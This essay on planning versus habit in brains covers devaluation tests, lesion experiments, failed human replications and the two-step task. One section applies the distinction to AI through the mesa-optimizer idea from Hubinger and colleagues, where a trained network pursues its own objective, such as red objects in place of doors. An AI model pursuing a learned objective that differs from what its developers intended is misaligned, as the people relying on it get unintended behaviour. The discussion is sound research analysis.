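# Arbitration between planning and habit in the brain, and what it suggests about planners inside AI systems

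## The two kinds of controller and the question about AI

People and other animals choose actions in at least two ways. They can work out where each option would lead and take the one with the best result, or they can repeat what has worked before in the same situation. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual. A controller is a process that can select an action by itself. A brain with two controllers needs a way to choose between them when they favour different actions, and researchers call this arbitration. Arbitration matters for AI because engineers have already built systems that combine planning with learned rules of thumb, and some safety researchers argue that training could produce such a combination without anyone designing it.

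### A driver and a closed bridge

Suppose a driver has gone home over the same bridge for years, and one afternoon the radio reports that it has closed for repairs. At the junction where the bridge road leaves the ring road, the driver may remember the closure, consider the longer route, and take the ring road. Or the driver may be talking to someone and turn toward the bridge anyway. Drummond and Niv describe much the same lapse in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, where people who have moved house take the turn for their old address while talking to a friend.

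Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a system can learn from rewards what to do, has terms that describe both drivers. A *state* is the situation the chooser is in, here the junction on the way home. An *action* is something the chooser can do there. A *reward* is a number for how good the immediate result is; for the driver, we can count each minute on the road as minus one. A *policy* is the rule that links states to actions. Sutton and Barto (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning*, note that a policy may be as simple as a lookup table or may involve a long search. *Value* is the total reward the chooser can expect from some point onward. A slow side street has a poor reward but may still have a high value if it leads to a fast road.

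Suppose the bridge is 5 minutes from the junction and home is 15 minutes beyond it, while the ring road takes 35 minutes. When the bridge is open, turning toward it has a value of −20 and taking the ring road has a value of −35.

*Model-based control* chooses an action by predicting its consequences and valuing them. It needs a *world model*, which is stored knowledge of which states follow from which actions. When the radio reports the closure, the driver updates one entry in that model, so that the bridge road now ends at a barrier. The driver can then recalculate the value of each route without having seen the barrier. Going to the bridge now means 5 minutes out, 5 minutes back and 35 on the ring road, so its value has dropped to −45 and the ring road is now the better choice.

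*Model-free control* skips the prediction. It relies on a *cached value*, a single stored number for how good an action has proved, with no record of what the action leads to. The number for the bridge road stays at −20 after the broadcast, because only experience can change it, and it changes by a rule of roughly this form:

new value = old value + α × (outcome − old value)

The bracket is the *prediction error*, the gap between what happened and what the old value predicted. The step size α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gap the learner adds to the old value after each trip. With α at one half, a first wasted trip of 45 minutes moves the cached value from −20 to −32.5. That is still higher than the ring road's −35, so a purely model-free driver takes the bridge again the next day. The second wasted trip lowers the value to −38.75, and the driver switches to the ring road on the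 third day.

This example still overstates how quickly model-free control learns, because it lets the driver learn from the whole trip at once. Standard algorithms instead update at every step. They add the reward just received to the cached value of the state just reached, and compare the sum with the old estimate. On the first trip to the closed bridge, the drive there takes its usual 5 minutes and the bridge's cached value is still −15, so the prediction error for the turn at the junction is zero. Finding the bridge closed changes the bridge's cached value first, and can change the value of the turn only on a later trip.

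According to Drummond and Niv, the driver can't simply correct the cached number on hearing the radio because it is a sum over everything that used to follow from the action. The learner has not stored the parts, so it can't identify the portion that depended on the bridge.

Model-based control takes computation and time. A driver with three ways out of each of ten junctions has 59,049 possible routes, and may miss the best one by considering only some of them. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) explain in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* that model-free methods decide fast but need many examples to learn from, while model-based methods decide slowly but can get by with fewer examples, provided the model itself is easy to learn.

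Cached values can guide choices well. If the world stays the same, enough experience brings them close to the true values, and the two controllers then lead to the same road. A bystander watching the driver on an ordinary day could not tell which controller was in use. Experimenters who want to tell them apart therefore have to change something, for instance by spoiling the outcome an animal has been working for, and see whether its behaviour changes at once.

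The division is also less tidy than the driver example suggests. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, write that the two kinds of controller are probably ends of a spectrum. Drummond and Niv add that brains likely use other methods, such as recalling a particular past episode and repeating what worked.

### Where the distinction came from

The idea is much older than the algorithms. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) proposed that animals learn by forming connections between situations and responses. Under his Law of Effect, a response becomes more firmly connected with a situation when satisfaction closely follows it, and less firmly when discomfort does. Under his Law of Exercise, repetition also strengthens the connection. He claimed that these two laws account for all learning, including what people call imitation and reasoning. In this account, the result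 of a response strengthens the connection, but the animal does not learn that the response leads to that result.

Edward Tolman, who worked with rats in mazes, thought this account far too simple. He argued that a rat builds something like a map of its surroundings, a *cognitive map*, and uses it to find its way. His best evidence was latent learning. As Dolan and Dayan recount, rats that had explored a maze with no reward in it later learned the way to a reward faster than rats new to the maze. They had evidently learned the layout while exploring, which is hard to explain if reward has to stamp in every connection.

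Tolman and his colleagues ran a version of the closed bridge with rats. They trained the animals to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked that path and opened a fan of new ones. More rats chose the path that ended close to the old food site than any other. The result is popular in textbooks, but a Korean review, *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, criticizes them for leaving out the follow-up studies. According to the review, students therefore take the finding as settled, when later results were far from simple and some researchers have wanted to abandon the idea of a cognitive map. A lamp also shone along the last stretch of the trained route, and if it stayed on during the test, a rat that had learned to run toward the light needed no map. The modern distinction does not depend on this maze. Dolan and Dayan point out that navigation may use special mechanisms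 for geometry, which is partly why later researchers moved to tasks such as lever pressing.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) translated Tolman's map and Thorndike's connections into reinforcement learning in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioural control*. The map became a world model with a search through it, and the connections became cached values. They saw a trade-off between the two, since caching is computationally simple but planning uses experience more flexibly and efficiently.

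Habit matches model-free control less closely than the literature often suggests. Collingwood (2025), in a doctoral thesis on action selection, observes that experimenters define a habit as a response that regular repetition has tied to a context, whatever its outcome, while most computational models have represented habits with algorithms that learn from reward. The experimenters' definition looks more like Thorndike's Law of Exercise, and the modellers' version looks more like his Law of Effect. It is therefore clearer to use *habit* for a pattern in behaviour, an action that a situation triggers and that persists when its outcome loses value, and to treat model-free control as one proposed explanation of that pattern.

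### A planner that training produces

An AI system can also contain both sorts of process. Its *planner* compares future courses of action before the system takes one. Its *heuristics* are learned rules that map a situation to a response without making that comparison. Chess and Go programs combine the two by design, using learned judgments to guide a hand-written search. A network that nobody built to plan is a harder case.

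*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave that case its standard definition. A system is an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, so it is not an optimizer, although the person who designed it was. Training a neural network is itself a search, over the network's parameters, and it may produce a network that also searches. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, and a plainer name is *learned optimizer*. Programmers write the training objective, but the learned optimizer's own objective is whatever happened to produce good scores in training.

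The two objectives can differ. In an example from the same paper, a developer trains an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that aims for doors and one that aims for red things would score the same there. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the trained agent may navigate expertly to a red object instead of a door. Hubinger and colleagues expect a learned optimizer in unfamiliar surroundings to follow its own objective more dependably than the one it was trained on, because it computes its behaviour directly from its own objective.

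That last step depends on the search producing the behaviour. Suppose the door-seeking agent also has a heuristic, left over from early training, that turns it left at every dead end, and that this heuristic often prevails. Someone who knew the planner's objective exactly would still predict the agent's path badly. Similarly, a capable system whose planner had the wrong aim would not pursue that aim with every action. It would behave more erratically, though not necessarily safely. Scott Alexander suggests in *Willpower, Human and Machine* that AI systems might suffer from weakness of will for about this reason.

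Hubinger and colleagues partly acknowledge the gap. They say they are assuming that search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. They also specify that "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to an agent inside it. This definition is reasonable, but it sets aside the mixed case, where search is one of several processes in the network and another process may choose the action.

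Their own sketch of why training would favour search makes the mixed case look quite likely. Imagine an environment with N different kinds of situation, each of which calls for its own policy. Training has a budget P of optimization power, which one can picture as the number of times it can halve the field of candidate policies. To build a network that can apply x units of search to whatever situation it meets costs f(x) of the budget. Training spreads the rest over all N situations, as ready-made tuning. Each situation then receives a total of

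(P − f(x)) / N + x

As N grows, the ready-made share contributes less to each environment, while x still counts in full because the network can search anew each time. Varied environments therefore favour search. But unless search uses up the whole budget, the best x leaves something in both terms, which amounts to a network with a planner and a stock of heuristics side by side. Hubinger and colleagues rightly call this a toy model. The formula adds the two contributions and has no term for cases where search ranks one action highest and a heuristic triggers another.

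### What it means for a planner to steer

To *steer* a system is to determine what the whole system does over time. A planner can do this in more than one way, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them.

The simplest way for a planner to steer is to win individual decisions. At the junction, planning favours the ring road, the cached value favours the bridge, and the car can go only one way. If the planner's choice usually prevails in conflicts like this, the planner steers. If the system takes an action that the planner ranks below another, something has *overridden* the planner. Only disagreements are evidence of which controller would prevail. When the bridge is open, both controllers favour it, so even a thousand drives across it would not settle the question.

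A planner can also set a goal and let heuristics carry it out. After choosing the ring road, the driver does not plan each touch of the brake or glance in the mirror. Nearly all of the driver's movements are habitual, but the plan still determines where the car goes.

The roles can also be reversed, with habit choosing the goal and planning determining only how to reach it. Kool and colleagues describe an experienced journalist for whom "obtain interviews" has been rewarded so regularly that its cached value makes it the day's goal. The journalist then uses planning only to work out how to reach a particular politician or dissident. In an AI system, this arrangement would be hard to detect because the behaviour would look thoroughly planned.

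Planning can also influence habit through learning. The driver goes over the new route several times at home that evening, and the next day turns onto the ring road without thinking. Kool and colleagues discuss a computational version of this called Dyna, an architecture Richard Sutton proposed in 1990. In Dyna, a world model generates imaginary experience, and a model-free learner uses it to update its cached values. An observer who looked for planning at the moment of action would find only a habit, because the planning that shaped it happened earlier. The habit can also persist after the reason for it is gone. When the bridge reopens, the driver may keep taking the ring road for a while.

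A planner that controls only a minority of individual decisions might still shape behavior over months if it keeps retraining the heuristics that override it. This is possible in brains because they keep learning throughout life. It isn't possible in a network whose weights are fixed after training, except perhaps in a limited way through whatever the network can store in memory. A planner inside such a network would therefore have to control the network's decisions, or set its aims, as each decision comes up.

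## Devaluation tests of whether an action still serves its goal

A rat that presses a lever for food may press because it expects and wants the food, or because it has pressed the lever hundreds of times. To find out which, psychologists make the food worthless to the rat and see whether it still presses. They call this an *outcome devaluation* test, and much of the evidence on habits in animals comes from it.

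### Spoiling the food

A hungry rat learns to press a lever for pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets less appealing to the rat while it is away from the lever, usually in its home cage. They either let it eat pellets until it wants no more, or feed it pellets and then inject it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Then they return the rat to the lever and count its presses while the lever delivers nothing.

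The dispenser must be empty during the test. If pellets still arrived, even a rat with only cached values would press, taste something it now disliked, and press less as a result. Without pellets, the rat can't learn this way. It can respond to the change only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) gives two similar criteria. The animal must know what its action produces, and it must be able to judge that outcome by its current needs.

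A rat that gets no reward will eventually stop pressing anyway, so a drop in pressing doesn't by itself show that devaluation caused it. Experimenters need a comparison, either with rats whose pellets haven't been devalued or with a second food that the same rat still wants. Using a second food also controls for general hunger, since the rat is about equally full after eating either one. Careful experimenters offer both foods again after the test to check that the rat wants the devalued one less. This check is routine in rat studies, but whether the devaluation worked has become the main point of dispute in human studies.

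In 1982 Christopher Adams reported that the result of a devaluation test depends on how much the animal has practised. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less once the food had made them ill, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose food was still good. Researchers call the longer training *overtraining*. Anthony Dickinson, who had developed the test with Adams, argued in 1985 that overtraining turns an action into a habit, but he did not think repetition alone was responsible. In his account, a rat that is still learning varies how much it presses, so it can notice that more pressing brings more food. A practised rat presses at a steady rate and no longer experiences that connection. Daw, Niv and Dayan later offered a different explanation, in which the planning system or the habit system takes control depending on whose estimates are less uncertain.

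Dickinson's explanation fits another finding that de Wit and colleagues mention. Rats become insensitive to devaluation more readily when food becomes available at intervals than when it depends on the number of presses. On an interval schedule, pressing faster earns hardly any more food.

But overtraining does not always produce a habit. Also in 1985, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla gave rats extensive training on two actions that earned different foods, then devalued one of the foods. The rats cut back on the action that had earned it. Dickinson's explanation can account for this, because a rat performing one action is not performing the other, and so keeps experiencing what happens when it stops. De Wit and colleagues cite a later experiment in which having a choice of actions during training was enough to keep rats goal-directed. The textbook claim that practice turns actions into habits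 therefore rests largely on animals trained with one lever and one food.

Experimenters can also leave the food's value unchanged and break the link between the food and the action, which they call *contingency degradation*. *Inhibiting Rho kinase promotes goal-directed decision making and blocks habitual responding* describes a version in which mice learn two responses for food. One response then continues to earn food, while the pellets once earned by the other arrive whatever the mouse does. A mouse that tracks consequences will favour the response that still works, while a mouse acting from habit will keep making both. This test is not interchangeable with devaluation, since some brain lesions make rats insensitive to a changed contingency but leave them sensitive to devaluation, as Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) note in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit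 induction in humans*.

### Removing one controller

These results might come from a single controller that becomes less flexible with practice. The main evidence for two controllers comes from experiments that damage parts of the brain.

The striatum is a large structure beneath the cortex that helps to select actions. In 2004 Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Bernard Balleine destroyed its outer upper part, the dorsolateral striatum, in rats and then trained them in a way that normally produces habits. Rats with intact brains kept pressing for sugar that had made them ill, but the lesioned rats pressed less. The next year Yin and colleagues damaged the rear of the dorsomedial striatum, which lies closer to the midline. These rats still pressed, but neither devaluation nor contingency degradation reduced their pressing as it normally would.

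Each lesion took away one kind of control and left the rat pressing under the other, as we should expect if either process can choose an action by itself. Lesions that only made rats slow or confused would not produce both results.

Two neighbouring areas at the front of the rat brain, the prelimbic and infralimbic cortex, show a similar split. *Inactivation of the infralimbic prefrontal cortex reinstates goal-directed responding in overtrained rats* (Coutureau and Killcross, 2003) followed up the pair's earlier lesion experiment, in which each rat earned about 500 rewards on a lever in one chamber and 50 rewards of a different food on a lever in another. Before each test, the rats had an hour to fill up on one of the foods. Rats with intact brains pressed the lightly practised lever less when they were full of its food, but being full of the other food didn't reduce their pressing on the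 heavily practised lever that earned it. The same rat, within a few days, was goal-directed at one lever and habitual at the other, so arbitration evidently doesn't choose a single controller for the whole animal.

The lesions removed this difference between the levers. Rats without a working prelimbic cortex ignored devaluation at both levers, and rats without a working infralimbic cortex were sensitive to it at both levers.

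The prelimbic result suggests that something like a habit is available early. After only 50 rewards, these rats pressed whether or not they still wanted the food. *Coordination des actions et des habitudes*, a French thesis, likewise concludes that the two systems can compete early in training. It also reports that temporarily silencing the prelimbic cortex at different stages showed that the area is crucial while a rat is acquiring goal-directed behaviour, but only for a time.

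The infralimbic result is harder to interpret because the surgery came before the training, so those rats may never have formed a habit. In the follow-up, Coutureau and Killcross therefore overtrained rats with intact brains and used a drug to silence the infralimbic cortex briefly, only at the test. Rats given the drug pressed less for the devalued food, while those given a dummy infusion kept pressing. The drugged rats had had no opportunity to relearn what the lever did, so they must have known it all along.

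The overtrained rats still knew the outcomes and could act on that knowledge, but some process that depended on the infralimbic cortex had kept it from controlling their lever pressing. Someone who watched only the untreated rats might have wrongly concluded that they could no longer pursue a goal at that lever. A planner that never controls behavior in the conflicts we observe may still be intact, and may regain control if whatever blocks it stops working.

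Later experiments partly support this reading. Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018), in *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, used light to inhibit the infralimbic cortex in mice as they made a habitual press. The mice became sensitive to a changed contingency again, so the area seems to matter at the moment of action. Haddon and Killcross (2011), in *Inactivation of the infralimbic prefrontal cortex in rats*, gave rats conflicting cues, some much more practised than others, and found that silencing the area reduced inappropriate habitual responses.

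But the infralimbic cortex does more than enforce habits. *The Role Of Infralimbic Cortex In Switching Between An Instrumental Behavior's Status*, another thesis, describes rats that had learned a response as a goal-directed action in one context and as a habit in another. Silencing the infralimbic cortex turned the goal-directed action into a habit, which could not happen if the area only enforced habits. Perhaps the area helps apply whichever kind of control the rat has learned for its present context, though this is a guess based on a single experimental design.

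### The trouble with people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to reproduce Adams's result in people. Thirty-one volunteers lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack. Sixteen did this on one day and 15 over three days. Images on a screen indicated which snack was available. The volunteers then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed to them. In the test that followed, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing.

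De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to show that longer practice makes people less sensitive to devaluation.

| People | Task | Practice compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 2 or 33 trials per signal | The experimenter disconnected one electrode |
| 72 | Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | The experimenter removed one earpiece |
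| 43 | Press a key to win coins | 32 and 160 trials per signal, in the same people | The screen announced that some coins now cost points |
| 64 | Press a key for sweets or corn chips | One day or three (about 1,900 or 8,600 presses) | People ate their fill of one snack |
| 51 | Press a key for sweets or popcorn | One day or three (about 2,100 or 11,400 presses) | People ate their fill of one snack |

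In all five experiments, people responded less for the outcome that had lost its value, and longer practice did not clearly weaken this effect in any of them. The noise experiment came closest to showing such a weakening, but the people with the most practice were no less flexible than those with the least. The two snack experiments closely copied the procedure used by Tricomi, whose effect was so large that 16 people should have been enough to detect it again. In both, the data were nearly four times as likely under a model in which practice made no difference to the devaluation effect as under one in which it did.

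De Wit and colleagues also noticed a possible flaw in the original study. Tricomi's volunteers heard on the first day that they didn't have to press for snacks they no longer wanted. The one-day group was tested that same day, but the three-day group was tested two days later, so what looked like habit may have been partly due to forgetting the instruction.

Two other teams repeated Tricomi's experiment, and neither found an effect of longer training. Pool and colleagues ran it at several sites. Gera and colleagues ran it in a scanner, in case the noise and stress of scanning had contributed to the original result. Most people in both training groups kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, so both teams proposed that one day of practice had already produced habits at full strength, which two more days could not strengthen further.

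Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think that most of these people's pressing was goal-directed rather than habitual, and that the experimenters had failed to devalue the goal. On this view, they still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it during the test, and they could have been collecting it for later or trying to get a high score.

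To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reran the task with 107 students, 55 of whom trained for one day and 52 for three. They replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that stood for money. The students then saw an on-screen announcement of a crisis, after which one of the two treasures would reduce their earnings. Both groups sharply cut their pressing for it. When the researchers sorted people by the method Pool and colleagues had used, 71 were classed as clearly adjusting, and most of the other 36 adjusted to some extent. Extra practice seemed, if anything, to make people more flexible, since this less responsive group contained 44 per cent of the people with one day of practice and only 23 per cent of those with three.

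This counts against the ceiling explanation but doesn't refute it. Losing money may be a much stronger reason to stop than being full, and an announcement on a screen encourages people to think. People could have formed a habit within a day that planning then overrode. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues accept that a test without time pressure would allow planning to override any habits. They also had no comparison group that worked to earn snacks.

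Their reanalysis of the earlier data addresses the dispute more directly. In both datasets, people whose liking for the devalued snack fell least, relative to the other snack, also tended to change their pressing least. The correlations were modest, at 0.20 in the data from Pool and colleagues and 0.28 in those from Gera and colleagues, so most of the differences between people remain unexplained. A better measure of wanting than a pleasantness rating might explain more. Some of the supposed habits probably occurred because people still wanted the snack, but the evidence doesn't establish that all of them did.

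A contingency test avoids the problem of appetite, because the reward stays as attractive as before. Molinero and colleagues ran three such experiments, with 50, 57 and 147 students, and registered their plans in advance. During training, a key press earned coins with probability 0.6 and waiting earned nothing. In the test, a press still earned coins with probability 0.6, but waiting now earned them with probability 0.9. The usual measure of how far an outcome depends on an action is

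ΔP = P(outcome given the action) − P(outcome without the action)

The payoff for pressing fell from 0.6 to −0.3, so anyone who wanted coins should have stopped. Each student had practised with one image for 24 two-minute blocks and with another for only 6. In the test, they reduced their pressing by about the same amount for both images. When Molinero and colleagues looked only at each student's first test in the first experiment, they saw a hint of more persistence after long practice. They designed the experiment with 147 students to follow this up and did not find it again.

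Some students did keep pressing, but they also tended to believe that pressing still produced the coins. Their seemingly habitual behaviour may therefore have come from planning with an outdated model of the world.

People do show signs of habit in other tasks. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (Watson, Gladwin and colleagues, 2022), volunteers collected ice creams from passing vans and scooters. Some ice creams earned points and others lost points, and in the test some of these values had switched. People did worse when a vehicle's ice cream had changed value than when it had not, which suggests that the old responses interfered. Longer practice made the responses feel more automatic but did not make people less flexible.

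A few days of practice may be too little to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new everyday habit. Or habits may form sooner, and people may suppress them when they have time to think, as experiments with hurried responses suggest. A devaluation test can't easily distinguish these possibilities, because it measures only the balance between the controllers. Someone who fails it may have a strong habit or weak planning. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often do badly on these tests. De Wit and colleagues suspect weak planning is the reason, though psychologists have often described people with the disorder as excessively prone to habit.

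### Habits that store no value

A devaluation test does not identify what an animal has stored, even when the animal clearly keeps performing the action after the outcome is devalued. The animal could be relying on a cached value, or it could merely tend to repeat past actions.

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig argued for the bare tendency in *Habits without values* (2019). In their model, a habit is a strength between 0 and 1 that links a situation to an action. Each time the animal takes the action there, the strength changes by this rule:

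new strength = old strength + α × (1 − old strength)

The strengths of the actions not taken shrink toward zero by the same fraction α. The rule does not use reward. Suppose α is 0.1, the habit starts with a strength of zero, and the driver from the previous section has turned toward the bridge 20 times. The habit's strength is now about 0.88. If the driver turns that way again and finds the bridge closed, the cached value of the turn will eventually fall, but the habit's strength rises to 0.89.

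Such a habit can still be useful, because a goal-directed controller picks good actions early on and the habit copies them. Miller and colleagues added an arbiter that gives habit more weight as habits grow stronger and as outcomes depend less on the animal's actions. Their simulated animals became insensitive to devaluation after overtraining, more readily on interval schedules, much as rats do.

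The model, which is close to Thorndike's Law of Exercise, would also explain a puzzling result that de Wit and colleagues describe. Two groups of researchers used a separate choice task to estimate how much each person relied on model-based and model-free learning. People who relied more on model-based learning adjusted better to devaluation, but reliance on model-free learning was unrelated to how well they adjusted. If habits are not cached values, there is no reason to expect model-free learning to be related to performance on devaluation tests. But the same result could also arise if devaluation tests in people mostly fail to detect habits.

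The lesion studies are difficult to explain under the simplest version of the proposal, in which habits only copy what a goal-directed controller chooses. Rats without that controller should then struggle to learn to press at all, but rats whose prelimbic cortex Coutureau and Killcross had damaged before training learned as quickly as the others. The lesions may have spared enough goal-directed control to get the rats started, or some other process that learns from reward may have trained the habit.

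Work on dopamine offers a version of the second answer. Neuroscientists have long linked dopamine to reward prediction errors, but Greenstreet and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a different signal in mice trained to choose left or right according to a sound. In the rearmost part of the striatum, dopamine release tracked how unexpected the mouse's movement was rather than how good its result was. Manipulating this signal changed how strongly the mice learned to associate a sound with a movement. In their simulations, reward prediction errors elsewhere in the striatum were needed to discover the rewarding choice, which the action signal then made stable. Sorting sounds is quite different from pressing a lever for unwanted food, so the experiment doesn't establish that an overtrained rat's habit works like this. It does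 show that the mouse brain has a teaching signal of the kind that habits without values would need.

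## The two-step task and the weight given to planning

Devaluing a food shows how an animal responds to one change, but not how much planning and model-free control each contribute when both are at work. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task in which the value of the outcomes shifts a little on every trial, so a couple of hundred choices are enough to estimate their relative contributions. Psychologists call it the *two-step task*, and it became the usual way to measure how much people plan.

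### How one reward separates the controllers

Each trial has two choices. The person first picks one of two symbols, A or B. Picking A leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen 30 per cent of the time, and picking B reverses these chances. Each screen offers two more symbols, and the one the person picks either wins money or doesn't. The chance of winning with each of these four symbols drifts slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so people have to keep learning.

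Suppose a person picks A, lands on the blue screen against the odds, and wins. A model-free chooser becomes more likely to pick A on the next trial, because A was followed by a reward. A model-based chooser becomes more likely to pick B, because the win raised its estimate of a symbol on the blue screen, and B leads there 70% of the time. If the estimated value of the best blue symbol rises by 0.2, the planned value of B rises by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, while that of A rises by only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

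When A leads to the pink screen as usual, both controllers respond to a win in the same way. Only the rare transitions separate them:

| What happened on the last trial | Model-free chooser | Model-based chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Leans toward the same first choice | Leans toward the same first choice |
| Usual screen, no win | Leans away from it | Leans away from it |
| Rare screen, win | Leans toward it | Leans away from it |
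| Rare screen, no win | Leans away from it | Leans toward it |

People therefore show model-free control when they repeat a first choice after a win, whichever screen the choice led to. They show planning when the effect of a win depends on whether the transition was usual or rare, which statisticians call an interaction.

### What people did

Seventeen adults each completed 201 trials in a brain scanner. The experimenters had told them that the chances of winning would change but the transitions would not, and that each first symbol usually led to one of the two screens. The participants had to learn which symbol usually led to which screen.

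The group as a whole showed both signs, far too strongly to be chance, but individuals varied. Of the 17 participants, 14 were clearly more likely to repeat their first choice after a win, 10 clearly showed the interaction, and 7 showed both. People also tended to repeat their first choice whatever had just happened, much as we would expect from the habits without values described in the previous section.

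To put a number on the mixture, Daw and colleagues fitted a model in which a person works out both kinds of value for each first choice and averages them:

Q = w × Q_MB + (1 − w) × Q_MF

Q_MB is the planned value of the choice, Q_MF is its cached value, and w is the *planning weight*, a number from 0 to 1. The higher a choice's Q, the more likely the person is to pick it. The median weight was 0.39, and half of the people had weights between 0.29 and 0.59. The mixed model described the choices better than either planning or model-free learning alone.

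If the model-free part of the formula learned only step by step, as in the closed-bridge example, a win would not affect the very next first choice. So Daw and colleagues added a setting for how strongly the final reward directly updates the first choice's value, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The median was 0.57, so people's model-free learning seemed to work both step by step and directly from the final reward.

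The scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, reflected both model-free and planned values. This was surprising because activity there usually tracks reward prediction errors, which most researchers assumed came from a purely model-free learner. Such a signal should have ignored the structure of the task, even in people who were planning. The planning component tended to be larger in people with a higher w, but that relationship is based on 17 people and accounts for roughly 30 per cent of the variation between them. Because the scanner measures blood oxygen, which reflects several kinds of activity, the result doesn't establish that dopamine itself carries planned values.

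If the finding is right, the two controllers are less separate than the formula suggests. Planning may compete with the model-free system at the moment of choice and also train it, much as planning does in Dyna.

### Why a weight is not a share of the decisions

In the formula, a planning weight of 0.39 does not mean that the planner determines 39 per cent of choices, as an example shows.

Let the best symbol on the pink screen win 80 per cent of the time and the best on the blue screen 40 per cent. (The first figure is slightly outside the range in the original task, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) The planned values of the first choices are then

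Q_MB(A) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

Q_MB(B) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52

Planning favours A by 0.16. Suppose that after some lucky trials the cached values are 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B, a difference of 0.2 in favour of B. The combined value of A is higher only if 0.16 × w is greater than 0.2 × (1 − w), which requires w to be above about 0.56. A person with a weight of 0.55 relies more on planning than on cached values but still favours B.

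If the cached values instead favour B by only 0.05, the combined values favour the planner's choice, A, once w is above about 0.24. A person with the median weight of 0.39 would lean toward B in the first case and toward A in the second, even though they rely on planning equally in both.

In general, if planning favours one action by m and the cached values favour the other by c, the planner's action has the higher combined value when

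w > c / (c + m)

The choice therefore depends on both w and how strongly each controller favors one option over the other. If one controller values the options almost equally and the other strongly favors one, the second will determine the choice even if it has less weight. In an unfamiliar situation, cached values have had little chance to diverge, so a small weight may be enough for the planner to determine the choice. After a long and well-rewarded routine, the cached values can differ so much that habit determines the choice even when the planner has a large weight.

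The winner's advantage may also be slight. With the median settings from Daw and colleagues, the model would pick B about 58 per cent of the time in the first case and A about 54 per cent in the second. Their model also adds a bonus for repeating the first choice from the previous trial, and its median size, 0.11, is larger than the combined gap in either case. In both cases, the person would therefore lean toward whichever symbol they had picked last time, even if planning and cached value together favoured the other.

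A single w also doesn't show how the mixing happens. Daw and colleagues assumed that each person's weight was constant throughout the experiment. A fitted weight of 0.39 might come from someone who blends the two values on every trial, or from someone who plans on some trials and relies on cached values on the rest. When a weak planning signal opposes a strong cached preference, the person who blends would nearly always follow the cached preference, apart from noise, while the person who switches would follow the plan whenever they happened to plan.

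Weights also differ considerably between studies. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* reports a mean of 0.63, which would tip the first example toward A. To check whether the method can recover a known weight, the researchers simulated choosers and fitted the model to their choices. The true and recovered weights correlated at 0.82, so the estimates are informative but far from exact. Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task*, examined how stable the measures are and used reaction times to make them more reliable.

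A low weight on planning does not necessarily mean that a person is bad at it. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes simulations in which planning earned no more reward in the original task than model-free choice did. Part of the reason is that A and B each lead to their usual screen only 70 per cent of the time, so the difference between their planned values is just 0.4 times the difference between the chances of winning with the best symbol on each screen. Because all those chances lie between 25 and 75 per cent, the better first choice raises the chance of winning by at most 20 percentage points, and usually by much less. Someone who sees this might reasonably not bother to plan. Researchers have since built a version that rewards planning more, and *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* analyses data from both versions. People's weights also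 change with stakes, mental load and stress, which later sections discuss.

### Choosers that look like something else

The larger worry is that the pattern of choices may not reveal the process that produced it. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) used simulations in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* to show that model-free strategies can, under some conditions, produce choices that look like planning.

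A model-free chooser can act like a planner if it has a richer description of its situation. Suppose that in some version of the task the pink screen gives more reward for a long stretch, and then the blue screen does. The chooser could learn two rules, "if pink has been giving more reward, pick A" and "if blue has been giving more reward, pick B". If it picks A, lands on blue by accident and wins, the win is a sign that blue is now the better screen, so the chooser follows the second rule and switches to B. A planner would make the same switch, but the chooser does it without predicting anything, by storing two responses and keeping track of which one applies.

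This matters most in animal experiments, according to *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*. Animals usually get long training and face a sharp contrast between good and bad options, so they have the time and the reason to learn such rules. The experimenters therefore reversed the transitions from time to time, so that A began to lead mostly to blue. After a reversal, a fixed rule linking blue to B gives the wrong answer, and an animal has to learn again what its choices lead to.

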